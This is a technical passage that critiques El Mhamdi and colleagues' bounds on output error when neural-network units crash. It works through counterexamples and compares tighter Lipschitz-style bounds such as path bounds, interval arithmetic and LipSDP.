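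The proof follows the worst-case derivation, with D_l now denoting a limit on the expected error in the input sum of any unit in layer l + 1. A unit in layer l crashes with probability f_l/N_l, in which case its output is wrong by at most C_l. Otherwise it passes on an expected error of at most K D_(l−1). If crashes in different layers are independent, the expected error in any one unit's output is at most

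(f_l/N_l) × C_l + (1 − f_l/N_l) × K D_(l−1)

A unit in the next layer multiplies these errors by its incoming weights and adds them up. Its absolute incoming weights sum to at most N_l × a_m^(l+1), so

D_l = a_m^(l+1) × [f_l C_l + (N_l − f_l) K D_(l−1)], starting from D_0 = 0

This is the earlier recursion with the largest row average in place of the largest weight. It works because D_l covers every unit in the layer, so it doesn't matter which unit has the largest outgoing weights.

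The largest row average is the layer's infinity norm divided by the number of units that feed into the layer. If only first-layer units crash, most of the layer sizes cancel and the bound becomes

expected output error ≤ (f_1/N_1) × C_1 × K^(L−1) × ‖W^(2)‖∞ × … × ‖W^(L+1)‖∞

Here ‖W^(l)‖∞ is the infinity norm of the weights into layer l. In the example, the two norms are 2 and 1, and the bound is again 1/2 × 2 × 1 = 1.

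The repaired bound is never higher than the worst-case bound, because an average can't exceed the largest weight, but it can still be much too high. With the output weights swapped, the true error is 0 but the repaired bound remains 1. The absolute-value path bound avoids this by using each weight individually.

For random weights, the repair raises the estimate only slightly. In a layer of 100 units with 100 inputs each and normally distributed weights, the largest row average is typically about a fifth above the layer average. An assessor can calculate the ratio of these two averages for every hidden layer after the first. If all the ratios are 1, the published and repaired formulas agree for a network with one output. A large ratio means the published estimate may be too low.

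### The 2019 restatement

The 2019 redefinition of w_m mentioned earlier uses the same largest row average. *Fatal Brain Damage* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Volodin, 2019), an early version of the paper on random crashes, presents the redefined formula as the original 2017 result. The new definition supplies what the proof for several layers needs, but *Fatal Brain Damage* doesn't describe it as a correction.

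The version with averages has two problems of its own. The first is that it is stated as a limit on the expected value of the largest error among all the outputs, but row averages limit only the expected error of each output separately. Suppose two hidden units each send 1 to a different output through a weight of 1, and one of the units, chosen at random, crashes. One output is always wrong by 1, so the expected largest error is 1. But each output's expected error is only 0.5, and the formula also gives 0.5. This matters for a classifier, which compares several outputs.

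The second problem is an indexing mistake. El Mhamdi and colleagues compute a layer's infinity norm as w_m times the number of units in that layer, when they should use the number in the previous layer. This adds a factor to their result, the number of units that can fail divided by the number of outputs. If one unit sends 1 to ten outputs through weights of 1 and crashes with probability p, every output has an expected error of p, but their formula gives p/10. They also prove a bound directly from the infinity norms, without dividing by the number of outputs, and this bound is valid even for the largest error. They note that the two results have different constants, but treat the difference as unimportant because both depend on the weights in the same way.

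In the supplement to the September 2019 version, they write the average bound in another form, using the sum of the absolute weights into a unit and each layer's crash probability. This form is equivalent to the repaired bound if the sum is taken for the unit where it is largest. They use it as a step towards a bound on the variance of the error. They left the variance bound out of the main article because the underlying bound performed poorly in experiments. They again credit the average bound to the 2017 paper without mentioning a mistake, and that paper appears to have no published erratum.

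### What remains of the published estimate

The average-weight estimate is still a guaranteed upper bound for a network with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, the bound also holds if only units in the last hidden layer crash, because the error then passes through no further hidden layer. In both cases, the bound applies to each output separately and uses the mean of the weights into that output.

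If earlier layers can fail, the estimate is a heuristic. Covariance between incoming and outgoing weights can make it too low, while the simplifications it shares with the worst-case bound, such as ignoring cancellation between errors, push it up. These effects may offset each other in a particular network, so the estimate can exceed the measured error, as it did in the MNIST experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. An engineer who needs a guarantee can use the repaired bound, which requires the same weights and hardly any more computation.

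## How close does the bound come to the measured error?

El Mhamdi and colleagues crashed units in small networks and compared the measured output error with their formula. For networks trained to read handwritten digits, they report that the average-weight estimate stayed above the measured error and fairly close to it. However, those networks appear to have had only one hidden layer, and most of the formula's simplifications matter only with more layers. In deeper networks, the worst-case bound can exceed the largest possible change in the output.

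### Three summaries of the measured error

The error depends on the input and on which units crash. For each number of crashes, El Mhamdi and colleagues summarise it in three ways:

| Summary | Over all combinations of crashes | Over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ω_av | average | average |
| Ω_mav | maximum | average |
| Ω_max | maximum | maximum |

For crash faults, the worst-case bound is an upper limit on all three. The average-weight estimate is an upper limit only on Ω_av, and only if the network has one hidden layer or all the crashes are in the last hidden layer. In the earlier example with output weights 2, −1 and 0.5, the estimate was an upper limit on the average error from a crash but not on the worst error.

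### The random networks

The random networks had four hidden layers of four units each and a single output. El Mhamdi and colleagues drew the weights from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, and they tried both ReLU and sigmoid units. Sixteen units can crash in only 65,535 combinations, so a computer can test them all. A random network has no target function, so they used its intact output as the target.

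In the ReLU networks, Ω_max was on average about a hundred times Ω_mav. El Mhamdi and colleagues attribute this to the size of the input space. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input value doubles every unit's output and therefore the error, so a few large inputs can cause much larger errors than typical ones do. A valid worst-case bound can't be lower than Ω_max, so for these networks it must be at least about a hundred times the error that the worst crash causes on an average input. In the sigmoid networks, Ω_mav was a good estimate of Ω_max, because a sigmoid unit's output never exceeds 1, however large the input is.

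The published plots for the random networks don't include the bound. El Mhamdi and colleagues varied K or the size of the weights, plotted the measured error on logarithmic scales, and compared the slopes of the curves with the powers in the formula. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui had earlier published a similar plot of error against K. Comparing slopes checks whether the formula predicts how fast the error grows, but not how large it is, because multiplying every prediction by a thousand would leave the slopes unchanged.

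### Why the error grows with K and the weights

In the ReLU networks, the measured error grew in proportion to K⁴. This happens in every ReLU network with four hidden layers and no biases, so it doesn't specifically support the formula, though El Mhamdi and colleagues take it as confirmation. A slope of K instead of 1 multiplies the values in layer l by K^l, as shown earlier, so it multiplies the network's output by K⁴. It also multiplies the damaged network's output by K⁴, because a crashed unit sends 0 whatever K is. The output error is the difference between the two outputs, so it is multiplied by K⁴ too.

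For example, suppose a crash reduces the output from 5 to 4. If K doubles, the intact output becomes 80 and the damaged one 64. The error rises from 1 to 16, but it is still 20% of the intact output. In a classifier, all the outputs grow by the same factor, so doubling K doesn't change which class has the highest output in either the intact or the damaged network. The steeper activation function makes the absolute error larger without making the network more fragile. Lowering K doesn't make the network more robust either, because it shrinks the output along with the error, and scaling the output back up restores the error. If the network has biases, this scaling is only approximate.

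For four layers, the formula from El Mhamdi and colleagues gives at most K³ if C, the largest value a unit can send, is fixed. It gives the fourth power, as they say it does, only because C also grows with K in a ReLU network.

The paper has a similar discrepancy about the weights. According to the text, multiplying all the weights by 10 multiplies the error by 10^L, which is 10⁴ for these networks, but the plot's caption gives 10^(L+1), or 10⁵. The caption is correct for ReLU networks without biases, because a network with four hidden layers has five weight matrices (one from the inputs to the first layer, three between hidden layers, and one from the last hidden layer to the output), and each contributes a factor of 10. The text's figure would be correct for a first-layer crash if C stayed fixed. In either case, the output grows as fast as the error, so the plot has the same weakness as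 the one for K.

In the sigmoid networks, by contrast, the error levelled off as K or the weights grew, because a sigmoid unit's output can't exceed 1. For K far below 1, El Mhamdi and colleagues report the same fourth power as for ReLU. This can't be right for a sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1, because when K is close to 0, every such unit outputs about 1/2, and a crash in the last hidden layer changes the network's output by about half of one output weight, however small K becomes. A fourth power would fit an activation function that passes through 0, such as the hyperbolic tangent.

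Another plot shows the average error from one crash at three depths. El Mhamdi and colleagues report that a deeper crash does less damage if K is below 1 and more if K is above 1. A single ReLU network without biases can't produce this reversal, because the error from a crash in any of its layers scales by the same factor, K^L. The reversal must come from sigmoid units, biases, or a comparison between networks with different numbers of layers.

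El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that designers should accept less efficient training in return for a low K. They trained 100 networks at each of several values of K between 0.1 and 0.3, but the standard deviation of the training times was about as large as the mean. They also report that small MNIST networks failed to train when K was above 1 or close to 0.

These runs measured training time, not fault tolerance. Showing that a low K helps would require comparing the crash errors of networks trained to the same accuracy with different values of K. Training could cancel the benefit, because halving K and doubling all the weights and biases into the hidden units leaves every unit's output unchanged, along with the errors after a crash and the worst-case bound. A trained network's fault tolerance therefore can't be judged from K without also knowing the weights.

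### The digit-recognition networks

El Mhamdi and colleagues also trained two kinds of ReLU networks on MNIST, with one output for each of the ten digits. One kind had three hidden layers of 8 units each, and the other had a single hidden layer of 48 units. They trained the 48-unit networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network learns not to depend on any of them. The dropout rate, the probability of switching off a unit, was 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

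For the 48-unit network without dropout, the average-weight estimate closely followed the measured average error, Ω_av, for up to five crashes. Measuring Ω_av took about 10¹¹ runs and two months. The paper describes the estimate as a safe one for that average. Vertical bars on the plot mark the standard deviation of the measured error, which shows how much the error typically varies but not how large it can get. The plot therefore supports the estimate as a limit on the average error, but not on the error from any single combination of crashes.

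This was an easy test for the formula. With a single crash in a one-layer network, the error passes through no further activation function and no second error can cancel it. The estimate uses the true average of the weights, so it can be too high only because it assumes that every unit sends its largest possible value. With five crashes, some errors can cancel. If the missing terms were equally large and had random signs, cancellation would make the estimate two to three times too high.

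Another plot covers all four dropout rates and compares the average-weight estimate with Ω_mav instead of Ω_av. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimate exceeds Ω_mav, which takes the worst combination of crashes for each input. If it does in practice, the other simplifications must have raised the estimate enough to make up the difference.

In this plot, the measured error was lower for the networks trained with dropout, and the gap between estimate and measurement widened as the dropout rate rose. The estimate was therefore least accurate for the most robust networks. El Mhamdi and colleagues regard the wider gap as an advantage because it makes the estimate safer. It could be a drawback for anyone ranking networks, since the formula may miss part of the improvement from dropout.

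From the estimates alone, they conclude that the network without dropout can't tolerate three crashes if the average error must stay below 0.15, while the other three networks can. They also conclude that only the networks with dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.3 tolerate one crash if the limit is 0.03. A high upper bound can't prove that a network fails, but these conclusions indicate how large the estimates were. In a one-layer network, the estimate is f × C × w_av, which is proportional to the number of crashes, f. For a single crash, it must have been above 0.05 without dropout, between 0.03 and 0.05 at a rate of 0.1, and no more than 0.03 at the two higher rates.

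Three details make it hard to judge how close the match really was:

- **The value of C.** The estimate is proportional to C, but the paper doesn't give the value used for these networks. A footnote suggests K times the diameter of the input space. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so if each pixel lies between 0 and 1, the diameter is 28 when measured as a straight-line distance but only 1 when measured as the largest difference in any pixel. The choice alone could change the estimate 28-fold.
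- **The type of output.** The theorem assumes that the output is a plain weighted sum, but El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the ten outputs as probabilities between 0 and 1. If a final function squeezed the sums into that range, it also limited the measured errors, and the formula doesn't take this into account.
- **The accuracy of the networks.** Test accuracy ranged from 65% to 97% across the MNIST networks, depending partly on how strictly El Mhamdi and colleagues constrained them to be robust. They don't give the accuracy at each dropout rate. A network with small, uncertain outputs can have small crash errors simply because it has little output to lose.

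The paper does not identify any plot of estimated against measured error as coming from the networks with three hidden layers. Those networks would test the products of weights and powers of K, which distinguish the general formula from the one-layer case.

### Four reasons why the bound is too high

The derivation of the worst-case bound replaces four quantities with their largest possible values. It uses a layer's largest weight for every connection in that layer, adds all errors as if they had the same sign, multiplies by the steepest slope of the activation function, and assumes that a crashed unit was sending its maximum value. An example with wider layers shows how much each simplification can matter.

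Consider a sigmoid network with three hidden layers of 100 units and a largest weight of 0.5 in every layer. K is 1/4, and one unit in the first layer crashes. Each of the two later hidden layers multiplies the bound by 100 × 0.5 × 1/4 = 12.5, so

output error ≤ 0.5 × 12.5² ≈ 78

But the output can't change by that much. It is a weighted sum of 100 units whose values lie between 0 and 1, and no weight is larger than 0.5, so no fault in the hidden units can change it by more than 50.

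The bound exceeds this limit because it uses the sigmoid's steepest slope, 1/4, for changes of any size. By the formula, the crash can change the input sum of a third-layer unit by up to 6.25, which at that slope would change the unit's output by 1.56. But a change of 6.25 in a sigmoid's input can change its output by at most 0.92. Using this value in the third layer would lower the bound from 78 to about 46.

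The random sigmoid networks from 2017 are a more extreme case. The largest of 16 weights drawn from their distribution is typically about 10, and the largest of the four output weights is about 7. If K is 1/4, each later hidden layer multiplies the bound by 4 × 10 × 1/4 = 10, so the bound for one first-layer crash is about 7 × 10³ = 7,000. But the output can't change by more than 4 × 7 = 28 if no output weight is larger than 7.

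A typical error can be far below even these limits. Suppose the weights of the 100-unit network are independent and spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and all biases are 0. The table replaces the four simplifications one at a time with typical values for such a network.

| Change to the calculation | Result | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| none (worst-case bound) | 78 | |
| mean absolute weight (0.25) in place of the largest (0.5) | 9.8 | 8-fold |
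| errors of opposite sign cancel | 0.15 | 65-fold |
| the crashed unit was sending 0.5 in place of 1 | 0.075 | 2-fold |
| typical slopes (about 0.19) in place of 1/4 | 0.04 | 1.8-fold |

The 9.8 in the second row is the average-weight estimate, 0.25 × (100 × 0.25 × 1/4)². It is more than 200 times the typical error of 0.04 because the estimate still doesn't account for cancellation, even though it uses average weights instead of the largest ones.

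Cancellation has the largest effect because the layers are wide. The sum of 100 equally large errors is 100 times as large as one of them if they all have the same sign, but typically only about 10 times as large if their signs are random, because a sum with random signs grows with the square root of the number of terms. The weights in this example have a root-mean-square size of 0.29, so each later hidden layer multiplies the typical error by about 10 × 0.29 × 1/4 = 0.72. The full calculation, 0.29 × 0.72², gives the 0.15 in the table.

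Each additional layer in a network of this kind multiplies the bound by 12.5 and the typical error by 0.72, so the ratio of the bound to the typical error grows by a factor of about 17 per layer.

Trained weights aren't independent, so the figures for a trained network will differ. If training gives many units similar roles, their errors may add up instead of cancelling, and the bound will be closer to the error. The inputs matter too, because they determine the units' outputs and slopes. An assessor who knows only each layer's size and its largest or mean weight can't tell how much cancellation to expect, because these numbers don't show the signs of the weights.

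### Later tests and the published code

In 2019, El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared several bounds with measured crash errors in sigmoid networks of about 50 units, trained to predict Boston house prices, and in random ReLU networks of about 20 units. The bounds included the absolute-value path bound and a product of spectral norms, which they equate with the worst-case bound from *When Neurons Fail*. Neither gave meaningful predictions of the size of the error. The only methods that did were the first-order estimate and a calculation that runs the network once for each possible single crash, both of which evaluate the network on a specific input.

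El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain why products of norms give such loose bounds. A matrix norm is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch any vector, but the vector a particular input produces is usually stretched less. Multiplying the norms assumes the maximum stretch in every layer, even if no single input can cause it in all of them. The same problem affects the gaps between upper and lower estimates of a network's Lipschitz constant.

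El Mhamdi and Guerraoui were also among this study's four authors, so it isn't an independent replication. They had a reason to point out the weaknesses of their earlier formula, because they were proposing a replacement for it. But their finding agrees with the calculation for the 100-unit network, where the largest overestimate comes from ignoring how errors combine on a particular input.

The code El Mhamdi and colleagues published in 2017 comes with the raw data from their experiments. The 2019 study's separate repository, *Code for the paper "Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit"*, has notebooks with saved results for most of the experiments, so a reader can redraw the figures without repeating the computation.

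An independent test of the average-weight estimate could use random samples instead of another two months of computing. At 50 microseconds a run, 10,000 runs, each with a random image and a random crash combination, would take half a second. The standard error of the measured average would be 1% of the standard deviation of the error. A researcher could repeat this for hundreds of trained networks with several hidden layers, for which the published comparisons provide the least evidence.

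## Can a tighter bound be computed from the weights?

Several data-free methods give tighter bounds than the 2017 formula, because they use whole weight matrices instead of each layer's largest weight. Most come from research on how much a network's output changes when its input changes. They also work for unit faults, because the layers after a faulty unit form a smaller network whose input is the faulty layer's output. The output error is at most the size of the change in that input times the smaller network's Lipschitz constant. Some of these bounds are exact on small examples, but those that take the least computation can be too high by many orders of magnitude in deep trained networks.

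### Products of matrix norms

The cheapest method multiplies one norm per weight matrix. If f units crash in layer l, then

output error ≤ s × K^(L−l) × ‖W^(l+1)‖ × … × ‖W^(L+1)‖

Here W^(l) is the matrix of weights into layer l, and s is the size of the change that the crashes cause in their own layer. Three norms are common. The last column shows each norm applied to one crash in the small two-layer example, where unit A has weights of 1, unit B has weights of 0, and the true error is 1.

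| Norm | s for f crashes | Norm of a weight matrix | Bound in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | f × C | largest sum of absolute weights out of any one unit | 1 |
| Euclidean norm | √f × C | spectral norm | 1.41 |
| infinity norm | C | largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit | 2 |

The infinity-norm bound doesn't contain f, so it covers the loss of the entire layer. If both first-layer units crash, the error and all three bounds equal 2. Since all three bounds are valid, an assessor can calculate them all and use the lowest.

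For a particular set of crashes, the assessor can also delete the connections of all other units from the first matrix, because those units' values don't change. In the example, this lowers the Euclidean bound to 1.

Computing the 1-norm or infinity norm takes only additions. Software usually finds the spectral norm by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) extended this method to convolutional layers, whose full matrices are often too large to store. The power method approaches the norm from below, so a certificate needs a small safety margin.

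El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested the spectral product on crashes. They point out that it grows exponentially with depth because a weight matrix rarely has a spectral norm below 1.

### The absolute-value path bound

A path is a chain of connections from the crashed unit to the output. The absolute-value path bound multiplies the absolute weights along each path and adds up the results. For crashes in layer l of a network with one output,

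output error ≤ K^(L−l) × Σ C_i p_i

The sum runs over the crashed units. C_i is the largest absolute value that unit i can send, and p_i is the total for all paths from unit i to the output.

One backward pass from the output gives p_i for every unit, without listing the paths. Each unit's p_i is the sum of its absolute outgoing weights, each multiplied by the p of the unit it leads to. The worst f crashes in a layer are those of the units with the largest C_i p_i. In the small example, p_i is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 for both first-layer units, so the bound equals the true error.

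For crashes in a single layer, this bound is never higher than the 2017 bound or the products of 1-norms and infinity norms. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* measures the improvement for input changes in 1,000 random ReLU networks with hidden layers of 10 and 6 units. On average, the path bound was 55% of the infinity-norm product, while checking every combination of active and inactive ReLU units gave a limit of 14% of that product. This check takes up to 2ⁿ calculations for n units, so it is impractical for networks of ordinary size.

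Much of the remaining gap comes from ignoring the signs of the weights. Suppose a unit sends 1 to two ReLU units, P and Q, through weights of 1, and P and Q have output weights of 1 and −1. If the first unit crashes, the path bound on the error is 1 + 1 = 2. But the crash can only lower the outputs of P and Q, by at most 1 each, and these changes affect the network's output in opposite directions, so the error is at most 1. It reaches 1 if P has a bias of 0 and Q has a bias of −1, because Q then sends 0 with or without the crash.

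*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* recovers part of this cancellation by splitting the slope of each ReLU unit, which lies between 0 and 1, into a fixed 1/2 and a remainder between −1/2 and 1/2. The signed path products can cancel in the fixed part (1 − 1 = 0). The bound takes absolute values only for the remainder, so it equals 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1. In the random networks, the refined bound averaged 29% of the infinity-norm product, but its number of terms doubles with every layer.

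### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lowest and a highest possible value. The earlier calculation of C for ReLU networks used it. To bound the output error, the assessor tracks an interval for the change that faults cause in each unit's value.

In the example with P and Q, the crashed unit's value changes by between −1 and 0. The changes in P and Q lie in the same interval, because a ReLU's output never moves in the opposite direction to its input sum and never moves further than that sum does. With output weights of 1 and −1, the change in the network's output must lie between −1 and 1, so the bound is again 1. The calculation takes little more than two forward passes and also works for sigmoid units, with K as the shrinking factor.

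Keeping the signs in this way can at most halve the path bound. For crashes in one layer, the distance between the ends of the output interval equals the path bound. Since the interval includes 0, one end must be at least half that distance from 0.

Using the declared input range can tighten the bound much more. Suppose unit A in the small example has a bias of −3 and the first-layer units send values between 0 and 1. A's input sum is then at most −1, whichever units crash, so A always sends 0 and the crash has no effect. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 0, but the path and norm bounds don't change, because they don't use A's bias. In a sigmoid network, the intervals also keep the bound from exceeding the range of values a unit can send.

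The intervals must bound the change in output directly. With a bias of 0, A sends between 0 and 2 in the intact network and between 0 and 1 after a crash. Subtracting these two ranges would allow a change of 2, but the true maximum is 1 because the surviving unit sends the same value in both networks.

The earlier sigmoid network shows how much these methods differ when one first-layer unit crashes. It has three layers of 100 units, with random weights between −0.5 and 0.5.

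| Method | Approximate result |
|---|---|
| product of infinity norms | 1,300 |
| worst-case propagation bound | 78 |
| product of 1-norms | 26 |
| absolute-value path bound | 10 |
| product of spectral norms | 6 |
| intervals for the change | 5 |
| spectral norms, with only the crashed unit's connections in the first matrix | 3 |
| typical error | 0.04 |

The path bound is about as low as the average-weight estimate of 9.8, and unlike that estimate it is guaranteed. The spectral product is even lower because a spectral norm accounts for some cancellation within each layer. Each extra layer would multiply the path bound by about 6 and the spectral product by about 1.4. The path bound can be lower than the spectral product in a sparse network such as the small example, where errors have few routes to the output.

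### Semidefinite programs

A tighter method looks for an algebraic proof that the error can't exceed a given limit. In the example with P and Q, let d be the change in the crashed unit's value, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the outputs of P and Q. Each of these lies between 0 and d, so a(d − a) and b(d − b) can't be negative. The output error is |a − b|, and

(a − b)² = d² − 2a(d − a) − 2b(d − b) − (d − a − b)²

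Everything subtracted from d² is zero or positive, so the error is at most |d|, which is 1.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, automated the search for such proofs with a method called LipSDP. For activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1, let z_i be the change in unit i's input sum and y_i the change in its output. LipSDP gives each unit a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest ρ for which

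ρ × ‖input change‖² − ‖output change‖² − 2 Σ λ_i y_i (z_i − y_i)

is never negative. The Lipschitz constant is then at most √ρ. An expression of this kind is never negative if its matrix of coefficients has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, for which standard software exists. In the example, the solution is ρ = 1 with both multipliers equal to 1.

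Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per unit, and LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but less accurate. LipSDP-Network, which adds multipliers for pairs of units and was meant to be the most accurate, doesn't give a valid bound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) cites published counterexamples and avoids the problem by using only one multiplier per unit.

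The example with P and Q also shows the mistake. Both units' input sums change by the same amount, and the extra constraint for the pair then forces their outputs to change equally. LipSDP-Network therefore allows a bound arbitrarily close to 0, although the true error is 1 when the biases are 0 and −1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, still presents LipSDP with the original set of multipliers, so an engineer who implements the method from the literature should check which version it is.

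On a 9-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. It also took about 12 minutes for a network with 500 layers of 100 units, but only because Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. Multiplying the bounds brings back some of the looseness of norm products.

For networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than two competing methods. Fazlyab and colleagues also conclude that the true Lipschitz constants were very close to a simple lower bound, the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices. But that product gives a reliable lower bound for a particular ReLU network only if some input can make all the units active at once. For example, a ReLU unit always outputs 0 if its bias is 0 and its only input is another ReLU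 unit's output times −1. A network with only these two units, one after the other, has a true Lipschitz constant of 0, but the product of its weights can have any size.

Later work has mainly made the method faster:

- Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split LipSDP's large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy.
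- *ECLipsE* (2024) works through the network layer by layer and reports much shorter computing times with comparable estimates. It can treat a convolutional layer only as a large fully connected one, and it leaves residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, to future work.
- *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses the input region to narrow the range of slopes for each unit. It can also bound any block of consecutive layers.

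The last of these fits unit faults best, because an assessor could apply it to the block from the faulty layer to the output. Its estimates come close to the exact sensitivity when the input region is small enough. But a crash moves a unit's value to 0, so the region must include both 0 and the unit's normal values. The near-exact estimates are therefore more relevant to small errors, such as rounding.

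These semidefinite methods were designed and tested for input changes, not crashes. They also still require a lot of computation. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that methods based on LipSDP still scale much less well than norm products. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes semidefinite programming as a leading method for verifying Lipschitz constants and the norm product as the "trivial bound". According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), the matrix in LipSDP grows with the network's depth, but the memory *ECLipsE* needs doesn't.

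### How rescaling a unit changes the bounds

The symmetry of ReLU networks described earlier holds for any positive factor. If an engineer multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function and every crash has the same effect on its output, but many of the bounds change.

The small example with all weights equal to 1 shows the effect. Both first-layer units output 1, and one of them crashes. Rescaling unit A by 10 changes its two incoming weights from 1 to 10 and its output weight from 1 to 0.1, while unit B's weights stay at 1.

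| Method | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| worst-case propagation bound | 2 | 20 |
| average-weight estimate | 2 | 6.05 |
| product of infinity norms | 4 | 22 |
| product of spectral norms | 2.8 | 14.3 |
| absolute-value path bound | 2 | 2 |
| actual output error | 2 | 2 |

The worst-case bound rises tenfold because it combines A's incoming weight of 10 with B's output weight of 1, although no path contains both. The path through A still contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the path through B still contributes 1 × 1 = 1. Rescaling by 1,000 would multiply the worst-case bound by 1,000 without making the network more fragile.

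The path bound stays the same even if the rescaled unit itself crashes, provided the assessor uses a separate C_i for each unit. The unit's C_i rises tenfold and its p_i falls tenfold, so their product doesn't change. A single C for the whole layer would bring the problem back, because the unit's larger value would apply to every other unit.

LipSDP-Neuron is also unaffected if the rescaled unit lies after the faulty layer. Rescaling multiplies y_i(z_i − y_i) by 100, and dividing that unit's multiplier by 100 restores the original expression. In LipSDP-Layer, all units in a layer share one multiplier, so changing it for one unit changes it for the rest.

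Although the path bound resists rescaling, it still depends on more than the function a network computes. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* compares two ways of building ReLU networks that approximate x². In one, the path bound grows linearly with the number of layers, while the norm product grows exponentially. In the other, both grow exponentially.

### Bounds for changes in the weights

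A weight fault changes the network itself, so a Lipschitz constant with respect to the input doesn't cover it directly. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, compare the path products of two versions of a network:

total output change ≤ max(1, largest absolute input) × Σ |φ_p − φ′_p|

The sum runs over all paths from an input or a bias to an output. φ_p is the product of the weights along path p in the original network, and φ′_p is the same product in the changed network. The total output change is the sum of the absolute changes in all outputs. For example, if a path has weights of 2 and 3 and the second weight falls to 2.5, the product falls from 6 to 5, so the output changes by at most 1 for inputs between 0 and 1.

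The theorem requires that no weight or bias change sign, although any may become 0. Suppose a ReLU unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, and both become −1. The path product is still 1, so the formula gives a bound of 0, but for an input of 1 the output changes from 1 to 0. An assessor can handle such a fault in two steps, first setting the affected weights to 0 and then to their new values. Each step satisfies the condition, and adding the two bounds gives a valid bound of 2 for this example.

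The number of paths is enormous, but two forward passes can compute the sum over them. The assessor replaces all weights and biases with their absolute values, sets every input to 1, and runs the original and the changed network. In an ordinary feed-forward network, the difference between their summed outputs equals the sum in the formula, provided the fault doesn't increase any weight's absolute value. Dead connections, pruning (deliberately setting weights to 0) and rounding towards 0 all meet this condition. If some weights grow while others shrink, the changes can cancel and the result may be too low to be a valid bound. One pass took 15 milliseconds for ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights.

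Crashing a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to 0, so the theorem also covers crashes. But for crashes, the path bound from the faulty unit is at least as tight if C_i is computed with interval arithmetic. For example, a unit with weights of 2 and −2 on inputs between 0 and 1 can send at most 2, but the path products from the inputs count both weights and allow for 4. The theorem's advantage is that it covers general weight changes and networks with pooling and skip connections. It doesn't cover attention, which transformers rely on.

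Gonon and colleagues' sum also improves on earlier bounds for weight changes, which multiply the largest change in any weight by a factor based on the network's size and norms. For a four-layer network of width 100, with inputs up to 1 and absolute weights into each unit that sum to at most 1, this factor is about 160,000. Gonon and colleagues prove that their sum is at most 40,000 times the largest change, and it can be far smaller.

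They tested the idea by pruning ResNet-18, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Their score for each weight is the sum of the path products that include it. Calculating every score took 32 milliseconds for this network and 61 for VGG16, which has 138 million weights. They removed between 10% and 80% of the weights, reset the others to values from early in training, and trained the network again. The final accuracy was the same as with the usual method of removing the smallest weights. When they randomly rescaled the trained network before pruning, the usual method chose different weights and accuracy fell sharply, while the path scores didn't change.

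Gonon and colleagues retrained the networks after pruning them, so their experiment doesn't show how much damage the pruning alone did. They also didn't compare the bound with a measured change in output. They discuss quantization (storing weights with fewer digits) only in theory.

### How far the estimates are from the true constant

Scaman and Virmaux proved that calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Researchers therefore estimate it with an upper bound computed from the weights and a lower bound, which is usually the steepest slope found at sample inputs.

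For networks with only two inputs, a fine grid of sample points gives nearly the exact value. Scaman and Virmaux trained such networks with 20 units per layer and compared the grid result with the spectral product:

| Weight layers | Spectral product | Improved bound (SeqLip) | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The spectral product was 5 times too high with 4 layers and about 1,100 times too high with 10. An improved method, SeqLip, considers each pair of neighbouring layers together, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. For wide layers, SeqLip uses an approximate search that can miss the maximum, so its result is no longer a guaranteed bound. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, SeqLip reduced the estimate from 36 million to 5.5 million.

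The gap can be far wider in larger networks. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that the spectral product for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, exceeded the steepest slope measured on 200,000 ImageNet photographs by about 40 orders of magnitude. Even before training, it was around 10²⁷. For random ReLU networks, *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) proves that the gap between its upper and lower bounds grows exponentially with depth but only logarithmically with width.

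Khromov and Singh's evidence suggests that most of the gap arises because the upper bound is too loose. In a small classifier with two inputs, the steepest slope at the training points was 136, and the spectral product was 389. Among one million points across the whole input area, the steepest slope was only 144. For ResNet18, they blended the images with the steepest slopes in search of inputs with even steeper slopes, but the slopes less than doubled.

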